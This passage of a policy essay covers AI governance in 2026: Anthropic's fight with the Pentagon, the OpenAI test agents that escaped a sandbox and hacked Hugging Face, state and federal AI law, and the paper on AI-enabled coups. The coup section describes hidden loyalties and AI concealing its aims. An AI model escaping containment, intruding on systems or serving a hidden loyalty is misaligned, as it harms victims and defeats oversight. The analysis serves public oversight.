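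The government responded on November 18 that the case raised no legal question broad enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with the April order, in which the same three judges found the questions novel and difficult. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. No order on the petition was public when he wrote on November 20. The government's appeal of Lin's first injunction was on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, and Axios expected the government to appeal her August decision as well (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

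### What Anthropic's rivals agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard for classified work a few days earlier. The terms OpenAI published allow use for all lawful purposes and include limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, tied largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. OpenAI said it would keep control of its technical safeguards. In an internal memorandum that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the reported safeguards as "safety theater."

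Anthropic's and OpenAI's written limits differ less than the dispute suggests, but the difference matters because a later defense secretary may be able to loosen limits that rely on current law and policy by rewriting the policy. Anthropic's two limits would have stayed in force until Anthropic agreed to change them. OpenAI's technical safeguards could still block some uses that its contract allows, though outsiders cannot easily tell how well those safeguards work on classified systems.

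Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. So did retired military officers, 149 former judges and the libertarian Cato Institute.

### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

Hegseth argued that the commander in chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives." Amodei holds no public office, so voters cannot remove him. The America First Policy Institute, a group aligned with Trump, made the same argument in a brief supporting the government. It added that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage, according to its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*.

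As an example of the risk, Michael said that in a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the company's limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, and nothing else in the record suggested that Anthropic wanted to approve operations. Still, a commander under attack should not have to wait for a company to answer the phone.

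Anthropic's case rests on a seller's right to decline to sell a product for a purpose the seller thinks is unsafe. The seller may know things the buyer does not, such as how often a model makes mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Anthropic did not claim the broader right to direct the military. Amodei wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and the Pentagon could buy a different model.

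The history of surveillance supports this kind of refusal, since secret programs such as SHAMROCK depended on companies' cooperation. The supplier's decision matters more with AI because, if a model does the work of analysts and soldiers, its maker is one of the few outsiders who could still object.

The public cannot rely on a company to protect it. Anthropic's limits protected Americans from mass surveillance while permitting offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Another company might set limits to suit its owner's politics or its largest investor. It could also abandon them for a better contract, and voters would have no say. The dispute showed that one company's refusal prevents little when its competitors are willing to sell.

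Hegseth's argument justifies replacing Anthropic much better than it justifies punishing it. Elected civilians can keep full control of the military by choosing another supplier, without threatening Anthropic's private customers or stopping the Treasury from using Claude. Anthropic's refusal was useful mainly because it was public. Congress and voters learned that the Pentagon wanted to remove contractual limits on two dangerous uses of AI, and they could decide whether the law should impose such limits.

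### What the courts could stop, and how quickly

Trump and Hegseth announced the ban publicly, so the courts learned of it easily. Anthropic sued ten days later, although it saw the Pentagon's full reasons only during the litigation. Much less is known about how the military uses AI. If the Pentagon had accepted both limits and then ignored them, Anthropic would probably have found out only through a leak.

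Lin could stop the boycott and the government-wide ban, but no court could make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's terms or write the same limits into contracts with Anthropic's rivals. Even if Anthropic had won completely, the military could still have used another model for the purposes the company had refused to allow.

Lin's injunction came 27 days after the announcements and took effect a week later, faster than the ruling in the steel case. By then, more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner had switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The D.C. Circuit ruled 206 days after Hegseth's determination. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline for removing Claude had passed at the start of September, more than three weeks before the court decided whether the removal was lawful.

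The government obeyed Lin's injunction for more than five months and, as she pointed out, identified no harm from doing so. It gave up little by obeying because the designation under section 4713 remained in force. MeriTalk reported that after the spring rulings, civilian agencies could use Claude, but the Pentagon and its contractors could not use it for defense work. Contractors still don't know exactly what counts as defense work. According to National Law Review, it is unclear whether the ban covers a company's accounting or personnel software that uses Claude, and some contractors will probably drop Anthropic entirely to be safe.

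Anthropic had the money to fight the Pentagon in court. On November 19 it listed its shares on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a public offering, according to Adevărul. The next day Michael said on television that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Trade associations for other contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without findings or a hearing. Few of those contractors could afford to litigate in two courts for most of a year, and a small supplier facing the same demand would probably sign.

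## AI companies, Congress and the states

Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" applies well beyond the military. A few people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI decide when to build a more capable AI model, which tests it has to pass and who may use it. In April 2026 Anthropic said that its Mythos model could apparently get past the defenses of banks and government agencies, and it limited access to customers it chose (AP, *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, 2026). That was probably the responsible decision, but no public official had to approve it.

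The companies' engineers can also use a new model before customers can buy it, including to help build its successor, and during that time outsiders know little about what it can do. Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI made developers share the results of safety tests with the government, but Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office. Nat Purser, whose group wants mandatory audits, argues in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee, because people increasingly can't tell why a model does what it does.

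### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the usual safeguards off, in an environment it intended to be sealed. AI agents, programs that do long tasks with little supervision, escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which stores AI models and datasets for other developers. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* reports that an unreleased model carried out most of the attack and that the agents downloaded source code. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* takes some of the dates below from OpenAI's own account.

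| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 26 | Models in testing reach the open internet, and a team at OpenAI notices |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | OpenAI finds an attack on its own systems and starts to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen passwords and keys, and realizes that its agents were responsible |
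| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside groups publish reports |
| Early September | A Senate subcommittee opens an investigation |

OpenAI made its announcement 56 days after its staff saw the first warning, about as long as the steel seizure case lasted. The company conceded in August that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

Hugging Face, the victim, told the authorities about the intrusion before OpenAI, the company responsible, did. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement when it went public on July 16, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI said it communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, but it could hardly have warned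 them before it connected the break-in to its own agents. Most members of Congress presumably learned who was responsible from the July 21 announcement. Hugging Face has skilled engineers who noticed the attack and could describe it, but a small hospital or water utility might have taken much longer to do so.

OpenAI also chose who would examine the incident. It named the security company CrowdStrike among its advisers and brought in METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study dangerous behavior in AI systems (OpenAI, 2026). METR and Redwood published 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the May warning, which mattered most for judging the company's management.

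In September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate's disaster management subcommittee, demanded internal messages and technical records from OpenAI by October 1. He accused the company of withholding important details and giving the reviewers "limited visibility" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent his own questions. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

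Nobody in government had clear authority over what had happened. No federal law required OpenAI to report that its models had escaped from a test. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally break into computers, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Cato Institute also points to a gap in civil law. Employers normally must pay for harm their employees cause on the job, but that rule does not extend to software agents. Hugging Face could still have tried to prove negligence. Congress could hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but only after the fact.

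### The accord and the federal inquiry

On September 29, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised, among other things, to have internal and external auditors assess the safety of their systems. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". Outside auditors might well have caught the May warning at OpenAI. But companies face no penalty beyond embarrassment for breaking their promises, and they can still decide how much the auditors see.

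The day after the signing, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The commission can compel companies to hand over documents and can sue them for unfair or deceptive practices, such as misleading customers about safeguards. It cannot license models or order a company to stop training one. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Slaughter*, Trump can remove any commissioner who pursues the companies more aggressively than he wants.

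Two weeks before the accord, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology. Ten House members, three of them Republicans, cited the Hugging Face attack and asked their leaders to urgently advance legislation, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, which also quotes Trump's and Johnson's remarks.

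### What the states can compel

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026) lists what the law requires:

- Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and review it every year.
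- They must publish a report on each new model's abilities, limits and safety assessments before releasing it.
- They must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, normally every three months.
- All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Developers may not retaliate against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and those employees can sue if they do.

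Only the attorney general can enforce the rest of the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the law relies heavily on publicity and employees. But the duty to report on internal use is an important advance, because it covers the months when only the company has the model.

California concluded that the Hugging Face attack fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The theft of source code hurt nobody, so it did not qualify, even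 though it was good evidence that OpenAI could not contain its agents.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required large developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. Eight of the state's representatives in Congress intervened against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, now says Newsom should have signed SB 1047. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. On November 18 the state published recommendations for new legislation, including safety standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways to respond to emergencies, according to *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona,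 2026).

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to supervise them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 regulates employers that use AI rather than the companies that build it. Employers must tell workers when they use AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal, and may not use it in ways that discriminate. This kind of law can protect people from a particular use of AI, but the state learns nothing from it about what a developer is doing with an unreleased model.

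### The attempts to override state law

Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to preempt, or override, state AI laws. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law aimed at AI. To win votes, the ban's sponsors cut it to five years and tied it to federal broadband money, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In November Republican leaders tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill.

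That December, Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the department has to convince a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or interferes with interstate commerce. The Wabash railroad won with the interstate commerce argument in 1886. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, defended the order to a House subcommittee, arguing that a "patchwork" of state rules helps the richest companies, which can afford to comply with all of them (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*).

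A frontier model is the same product in every state, and fifty different sets of tests would waste a great deal of effort. But the ban of 2025 would have removed state rules without putting federal ones in their place. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* compares it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which barred states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services but left alone their laws on lost luggage and airport zoning. Electricity is a similar case. Starting in 1907, states took over most regulation of power companies. After courts struck down state rules on interstate sales, Congress gave a federal commission authority over those sales in 1935 and left retail sales to the states. In LawAI's view, Congress should preempt narrow categories of state law one at a time, after deciding what the federal rule should be.

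The usual compromise is an exception for "generally applicable" laws, but it is unclear which laws qualify. SB 53 probably would not, because it singles out AI companies. The Illinois rule on employers is part of a general civil rights law but mentions AI by name, so a court could plausibly decide either way. LawAI found no cases that settle what the phrase means for AI.

### Bills in the next Congress

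On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed the best-known and most ambitious federal bill, which would ban "superintelligence". They defined this as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before building a model and get final approval before releasing it. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people or help design biological weapons. Existing models arguably have some of these abilities, so how much the bill banned would depend on how officials interpreted that list.

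Other proposals are narrower. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, is writing a bill that would require developers to work with government experts to test whether their models could help with nuclear or biological attacks. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has shown interest in it, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. In the House, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is revising the FRONTIER Act, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. The new version would require more incident reports and audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

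Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If all Democrats vote together, they can pass any bill in the House, but they need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. A strict licensing law has almost no chance of winning that many Republican votes. Cruz said in November that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", which makes rules on testing or mandatory incident reports more plausible. Democrats could also attach such rules to a spending or defense bill that Trump would not want to veto.

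The new majorities will not need Trump's signature to investigate. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the inquiries that members have promised, including inquiries into AI companies and their work for the government. Congress could subpoena the records from May that METR and Redwood did not review. If a company refused, Congress could ask the Justice Department to prosecute, but the department answers to Trump. Congress could also go to court itself, which takes months. Most companies prefer to negotiate, partly because a public refusal looks bad.

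### Who would explain the documents?

The records would help Congress only if someone there could understand them. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study new technologies on its behalf. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. The office produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, later a defense secretary, which concluded that a near-perfect defense against Soviet missiles was too unlikely to be the basis of national policy. The Pentagon demanded that the office withdraw the paper. The office refused, and outside reviewers backed it.

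The Republican majority elected in 1994 stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which closed in 1995. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) blames the closure on hostility to independent expertise and wants Congress to rebuild the office. He notes that six large technology companies now employ roughly 350 lobbyists, or one for every 1.5 members of Congress. Critics in 1995 also complained, more fairly, that many of the office's studies took a year or more. At that speed, a report on a frontier AI model would come out after the company had replaced the model. The Government Accountability Office has a technology team that does some of the same work, but the team is small for the task.

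Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so it could reopen the office by funding it. That would cost little, since the old office spent about $22 million a year. The new office would have to produce assessments within weeks and hire people whom AI companies can pay several times as much. It would also need a legal right to see unreleased models. Without that right, its experts could read only what companies publish and would be in much the same position as the reviewers last August.

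#### The proposed joint committee

Several Democrats want Congress to create a committee on AI. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland supports a joint one with members from both chambers, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues for a joint select committee to deal with the danger of automating AI research. The precedent is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which knew its subject far better than the rest of Congress but came to promote the nuclear industry.

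Some incoming House chairs have already lobbied against a select panel, and Cruz said it "makes no sense" to take AI away from committees like his. Van Hollen lost the contest for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on December 1, and Schumer has not taken a position. The existing committees are partly protecting their jurisdictions, but they also already have bills, while a new committee would need time to hire staff. Unless the new committee could write legislation and require officials to keep it informed, as the atomic committee could, it would mostly hold hearings.

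Zoë Baird prefers a bipartisan commission that includes people from outside government. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) cites the commissions that followed the end of the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. Congress does not always follow all of a commission's advice, however. It reorganized the intelligence agencies largely as the 9/11 Commission advised, but it did not adopt the commission's proposal for a single joint committee to oversee them.

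### A power to stop models is a power over companies

The Cato Institute warns that if Congress let the government shut down dangerous AI models, a president could use the same power against a company he dislikes. People use these models to do research and run political campaigns, so an official who can shut one down can also suppress answers that displease him. The blacklisting of Anthropic makes this a practical concern. But protections against such abuse would also slow the government's response to a real emergency.

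Cato's writers want Congress to set a trigger that leaves officials little room for interpretation. They point to a draft bill from Anthropic that defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. They would name one agency to make the decision, require it to persuade a judge first and put the burden of proof on the government.

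A numerical trigger works well for harm that has already happened, because people can count deaths and dollars, but it is much less objective when officials have to predict harm. The Hugging Face attack fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion, so under a strict reading the government could not have acted. Under a looser reading, it could have argued that agents capable of this attack might cause a catastrophe next time. That argument is reasonable, but a hostile administration could make it about almost any frontier model. Congress could reduce this problem by basing triggers on events, such as a model breaking into a computer outside the company.

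Requiring a judge's approval is a stronger protection, but approval might come too slowly. OpenAI's agents did much of their work at Hugging Face in under 13 hours. In an emergency, the attorney general can authorize a wiretap under FISA immediately but must apply to the court within seven days. A law on AI could similarly allow a pause of a few days that ended automatically unless a judge extended it. Cato would object to letting officials act first. A short pause at the wrong moment could still hurt a company, though the damage would be limited.

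Judges can enforce only the limits that Congress writes, and the D.C. Circuit read those limits loosely in Anthropic's case. Courts would likely be just as deferential under a statute that let officials stop any model posing "unacceptable risks," especially if the government relied on classified evidence.

The choice between a license and a stop order also determines who suffers from delay, a question that was central to railroad regulation. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a company could not release a model until the department approved it, so a president could punish the company by leaving its application unanswered. With a stop order, the company could release the model unless officials acted and defended their reasons. A stop order is therefore safer if the greatest danger is a vindictive president, but a license is safer if the greatest danger is a reckless company, because some harms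 can't be undone.

After *Slaughter*, Congress probably cannot give this power to an agency independent of the president. Congress could still divide the work, for instance by letting an office in the legislative branch inspect models while only a court could stop one. State attorneys general also divide power, since no president can fire them. They have political enemies of their own, but a company they treat unfairly can challenge them in federal court.

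Powers to demand information are harder to abuse than powers to stop a product, and a bill granting them could win enough Republican votes to override a veto. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* supports some preparation now, partly because a frightened public might later demand badly designed bans. If federal law had required OpenAI to report the escape of May 26, officials would have had more than six weeks to question the company before the attack. They would still have needed authority to act if its answers were poor.

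## Soldiers, automated forces and the risk of a coup

A president who loses in court or at the polls still commands the armed forces until his term ends. The law limits how he may use them inside the country, and he depends on soldiers being willing to carry out his orders. If machines replaced enough of those soldiers, he would depend much less on people's willingness to obey.

### When a president may use troops at home

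The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. Congress later extended the ban to the other armed services. The ban covers National Guard troops once the president has called them into federal service, but not while they are under a governor's command. The Justice Department, which is itself part of the executive branch, almost never prosecutes anyone under the Act. The Act matters mostly because governors cite it in court and military lawyers tell commanders to follow it.

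The main exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of laws that Congress passed between 1792 and 1871. A president may use it to help a state that asks for troops, to enforce federal law when rebellion or obstruction makes ordinary enforcement "impracticable", or to protect people's constitutional rights when a state fails to. Dwight Eisenhower used it in 1957 so that nine Black students could attend a high school in Little Rock, Arkansas. George H. W. Bush used it in 1992, at California's request, during riots in Los Angeles.

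The Insurrection Act has no time limit and requires no vote in Congress, and the president decides whether the facts justify using it. In 1827 the Supreme Court treated a president's decision under an earlier militia law as final. *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and the Statutory History* (Braver, 2026) argues that a court must examine the history of these statutes before deciding whether to defer to the president. *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (McCord, 2026) describes the existing laws as outdated and open to abuse, and calls for a single statute with enforceable limits and judicial review.

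### The deployments of 2025

In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, Donald Trump took control of 4,000 members of California's National Guard over the objection of Governor Gavin Newsom. No president had deployed a state's Guard without the governor's permission since 1965, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court lets Trump keep control of National Guard troops*. Trump relied on a less familiar statute instead of the Insurrection Act. The statute, quoted in Somin's *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (2026), lets a president call up the Guard if the country faces invasion or rebellion, or the danger of either, or if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United States".

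California sued, and Judge Charles Breyer ruled against Trump within days. A week later, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended Breyer's order. They held that courts could review the president's decision but owed it great deference. After a trial, Breyer (2025) ruled in September that the troops had also violated the Posse Comitatus Act by doing police work such as crowd control and traffic blockades. The Ninth Circuit suspended that ruling too.

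In October Trump used the same statute to send 300 Guard members to Chicago. Judge April Perry blocked the deployment on October 9. She found "no credible evidence" of a danger of rebellion in Illinois, according to WTTW News' *Supreme Court Upholds Block of Trump’s National Guard Deployment*. On December 23 the Supreme Court voted six to three to leave her order in force.

The case, *Trump v. Illinois*, depended on what "regular forces" means. The administration said the phrase referred to civilian law enforcement, so Trump could call up the Guard whenever federal agents could not cope. The majority thought it probably meant the regular military. Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025) explains that, on that reading, the president probably can't use this statute where he has no authority to send active-duty troops. The Posse Comitatus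 Act usually prohibits sending them to enforce the law, and Trump had not cited an exception.

The administration then gave way in California as well, agreeing to let a ruling by Breyer take effect during its appeal. On December 31 the Ninth Circuit let Newsom regain control of the state's National Guard (Bloomberg Government's *National Guard Troops in LA to Return to Newsom’s Control* (2025)).

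On October 23, 2026, the same three-judge appeals panel that had sided with Trump in June 2025 ruled two to one against him in *Newsom v. Trump*. Judge Jennifer Sung wrote that a rebellion is a "violent, armed, organized, open and avowed uprising against the government as a whole", according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). She found that the claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles fell outside the "range of honest judgment." One of the panel's two Trump appointees joined her, and the other dissented because the administration had wanted to drop its appeal, Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reports.

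This was a reasonably good result for the courts. Nobody could hide thousands of soldiers in a city, the governors had good lawyers, and the administration withdrew when it lost. But Los Angeles had federal troops for about six months, and the Ninth Circuit's final ruling came sixteen months after they arrived. Because the judges deferred to the government, they also depended on its account of the facts. In the fall of 2025, another Ninth Circuit panel sided with Trump over Portland, Oregon, relying partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false.

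The rulings also left the administration other ways to use troops inside the country. Neither court limited the Insurrection Act. Guard troops remain in Washington, D.C., under a different law, according to UA.News' *US court rules Trump’s California National Guard deployment unlawful*. Near the Mexican border, the administration has declared large areas around bases "national defense areas", where soldiers may arrest intruders. Cushing and Masnick, in *posse comitatus*, call this a workaround for the 1878 Act and report that the Justice Department issued a memorandum defending military arrests of migrants.

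### Why a coup needs many people

In each of these cases, the government claimed to be acting lawfully and stopped when the courts finally disagreed. In a coup, one person or a small group takes control of the state illegally. Officers carry out a military coup, usually within days. In an executive coup, an elected leader removes the checks on his power, often over many years, as happened in Venezuela.

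In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on interviews with people who took part in Ghana's coups to explain how military coups work. Singh argues that most officers want above all to avoid fighting their own country's soldiers. Each officer therefore backs the side he expects the others to back, even if he prefers the other side.

The plotters' main task is to make success look certain. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson describes some of the methods in Singh's book. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them, or they gather the commanders in one room, declare that everyone present has agreed and wait for someone to object. If nobody does, each commander concludes that the others support the coup. A tenth of the army can win this way, because officers who support the old government cannot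 safely find out how many others do.

Shared expectations can also defeat a coup. On February 23, 1981, Spanish civil guards took the lower house of parliament hostage, and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. Several regional commanders waited to see what the others would do. King Juan Carlos telephoned them and then appeared on television in uniform to defend the constitution. Every officer now knew that the others had heard the king, and the coup collapsed by the next day.

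#### How refusals spread

Suppose a president illegally orders ten army units to close Congress. The boldest commander will refuse whatever the others do. The next will refuse if at least one other has, the next if two have, and so on up to the most cautious, who will refuse only if all nine others have. The first refusal leads to a second, those two lead to a third, and soon all ten have refused.

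If machines that obey every order replace only the boldest commander's unit, nobody starts the chain and all ten units obey. If they replace only the fifth boldest commander's unit, the chain stops after four refusals. Averaged over all ten possible replacements, 4.5 commanders refuse. The table compares this with a group of commanders who would each refuse regardless of the others.

| Units replaced by obedient machines | Refusals if every commander would refuse regardless | Average refusals if each waits for others |
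|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.8 |

Machines therefore do more than replace individual people who might have refused. They also break the chain that would have persuaded others to refuse.

Real officers' readiness to refuse does not vary so evenly. If four of the ten would refuse regardless, and the other six would join once three had refused, then replacing any one unit would leave the other nine refusing. American officers swear an oath to the Constitution and mostly expect their colleagues to keep it, so they may be closer to this example. But replacing the units of two of the four firmest commanders would leave only two refusals, and a plotter would most want to replace those commanders.

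South Korea showed how much reluctant soldiers can matter. On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag legislators out. The troops did not do so, and within three hours of the declaration 190 legislators had voted to end martial law. Automated forces given the same order would have cleared the chamber unless someone had designed them to refuse it.

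### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Military coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be. The paper argues that AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking could remove this protection. Such systems were well beyond the AI of 2025. The paper identifies three ways they would make a coup easier.

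| Risk | What happens | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to office-holders | AI replaces soldiers or officials and puts a leader's orders above the law | Machines can do the work of at least a few battalions, and the leader overcomes objections to giving him control |
| Hidden loyalty | AI appears to serve the public but secretly serves one person | The loyalty survives every test, and the government uses the system widely |
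| Exclusive access | A few people keep the most capable AI to themselves | One developer gets far ahead, or its leaders shut out colleagues and overseers, and nobody stops them in time |

A president could openly call for military robots that obey the commander in chief, as soldiers do, and say that a war leaves no time to argue about it. Davidson thinks this arrangement would violate the spirit of the Constitution but is not confident that the text forbids it. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for making sure those instructions are legal. If the military removed the operators and kept the same software, nobody would be left to check the instructions. The same change in civilian agencies would remove the officials who now object, delay or resign.

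A hidden loyalty would more likely come from the head of an AI company, who has no public claim to command the army. In experiments, researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims, though the paper describes the deception so far as basic and easy to discover. It warns that a company far ahead of its auditors could hide a loyalty from them, especially if AI had replaced most of the employees who might notice.

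A small group with exclusive access to the AI might not need the army's cooperation. It could use the AI to hack the military's automated weapons, or to design and build new ones in secret. It could also use the AI for political strategy, to win elections and find legal ways around the checks on its power. The paper predicts that leaders will demand unmonitored access on grounds of security or productivity.

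#### How likely do they think it is?

*AI-Enabled Coups* does not estimate how likely an AI-enabled coup is. In the interview, Davidson put the chance of one in the United States at 10 percent, a figure he called "very made up". The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives his estimate as 10 percent over the next 30 years.

He thought it fairly likely that a few companies would develop extremely capable AI and that their leaders would use it to gain some power. He was less sure that any of them would take an outrageous step, or that the plan would then work. He gave the two uncertain steps about 40 percent each, which makes 16 percent together, and described the result as roughly in the range of 10 percent. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a president and a company are separate routes to a coup. Using 20 percent for each step would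 give 4 percent, and using 60 percent would give 36 percent. The estimate cannot be tested against any past case, so it is best read as a sign that he takes the danger seriously.

### How strong are the objections?

#### Machines need people

Armed forces need fuel, ammunition, repairs and communications, and the people who provide these could refuse to support a coup. Davidson adds that secretly making military AI loyal to a plotter would be difficult, because an automated military would use hundreds of different AI systems to run hundreds of kinds of equipment. The plotter would need control over enough of these systems, while officers and contractors who already worry about Chinese sabotage reviewed the designs.

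This objection is strong against one company secretly controlling the whole military, but weaker against a quick coup by a president. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, and drones that are already fueled and armed do not need a mechanic's cooperation until later. Civilian support has mattered most after the takeover. Davidson gives the example of Ghana, where a military government returned power to civilians because so much of society would no longer cooperate. As machines take over repairs, supply and civilian jobs, military support crews and civilians will both lose leverage.

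Requiring a person to approve an automated unit's orders checks the president only if that person can refuse and the president cannot quickly find someone else who will approve them. The nuclear chain of command already had this problem.

#### Rivals have AI too

Congress, governors, newspapers and competing companies would have their own AI to detect a plot and plan against it. That would help a great deal against a group relying on better strategy or hacking, as long as their systems were nearly as good as the group's. It would help much less against robots openly loyal to the president because, as Davidson points out, the president's opponents can't install their own software on the government's robots.

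Greater concentration weakens this objection, though greater automation does not necessarily do so. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, the leading company might turn a lead of a few months into a very large one. The government could also merge the leading developers into a single project for security. *AI-Enabled Coups* opposes this unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, because a single project would be very hard for outsiders to audit.

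#### Adoption is slow

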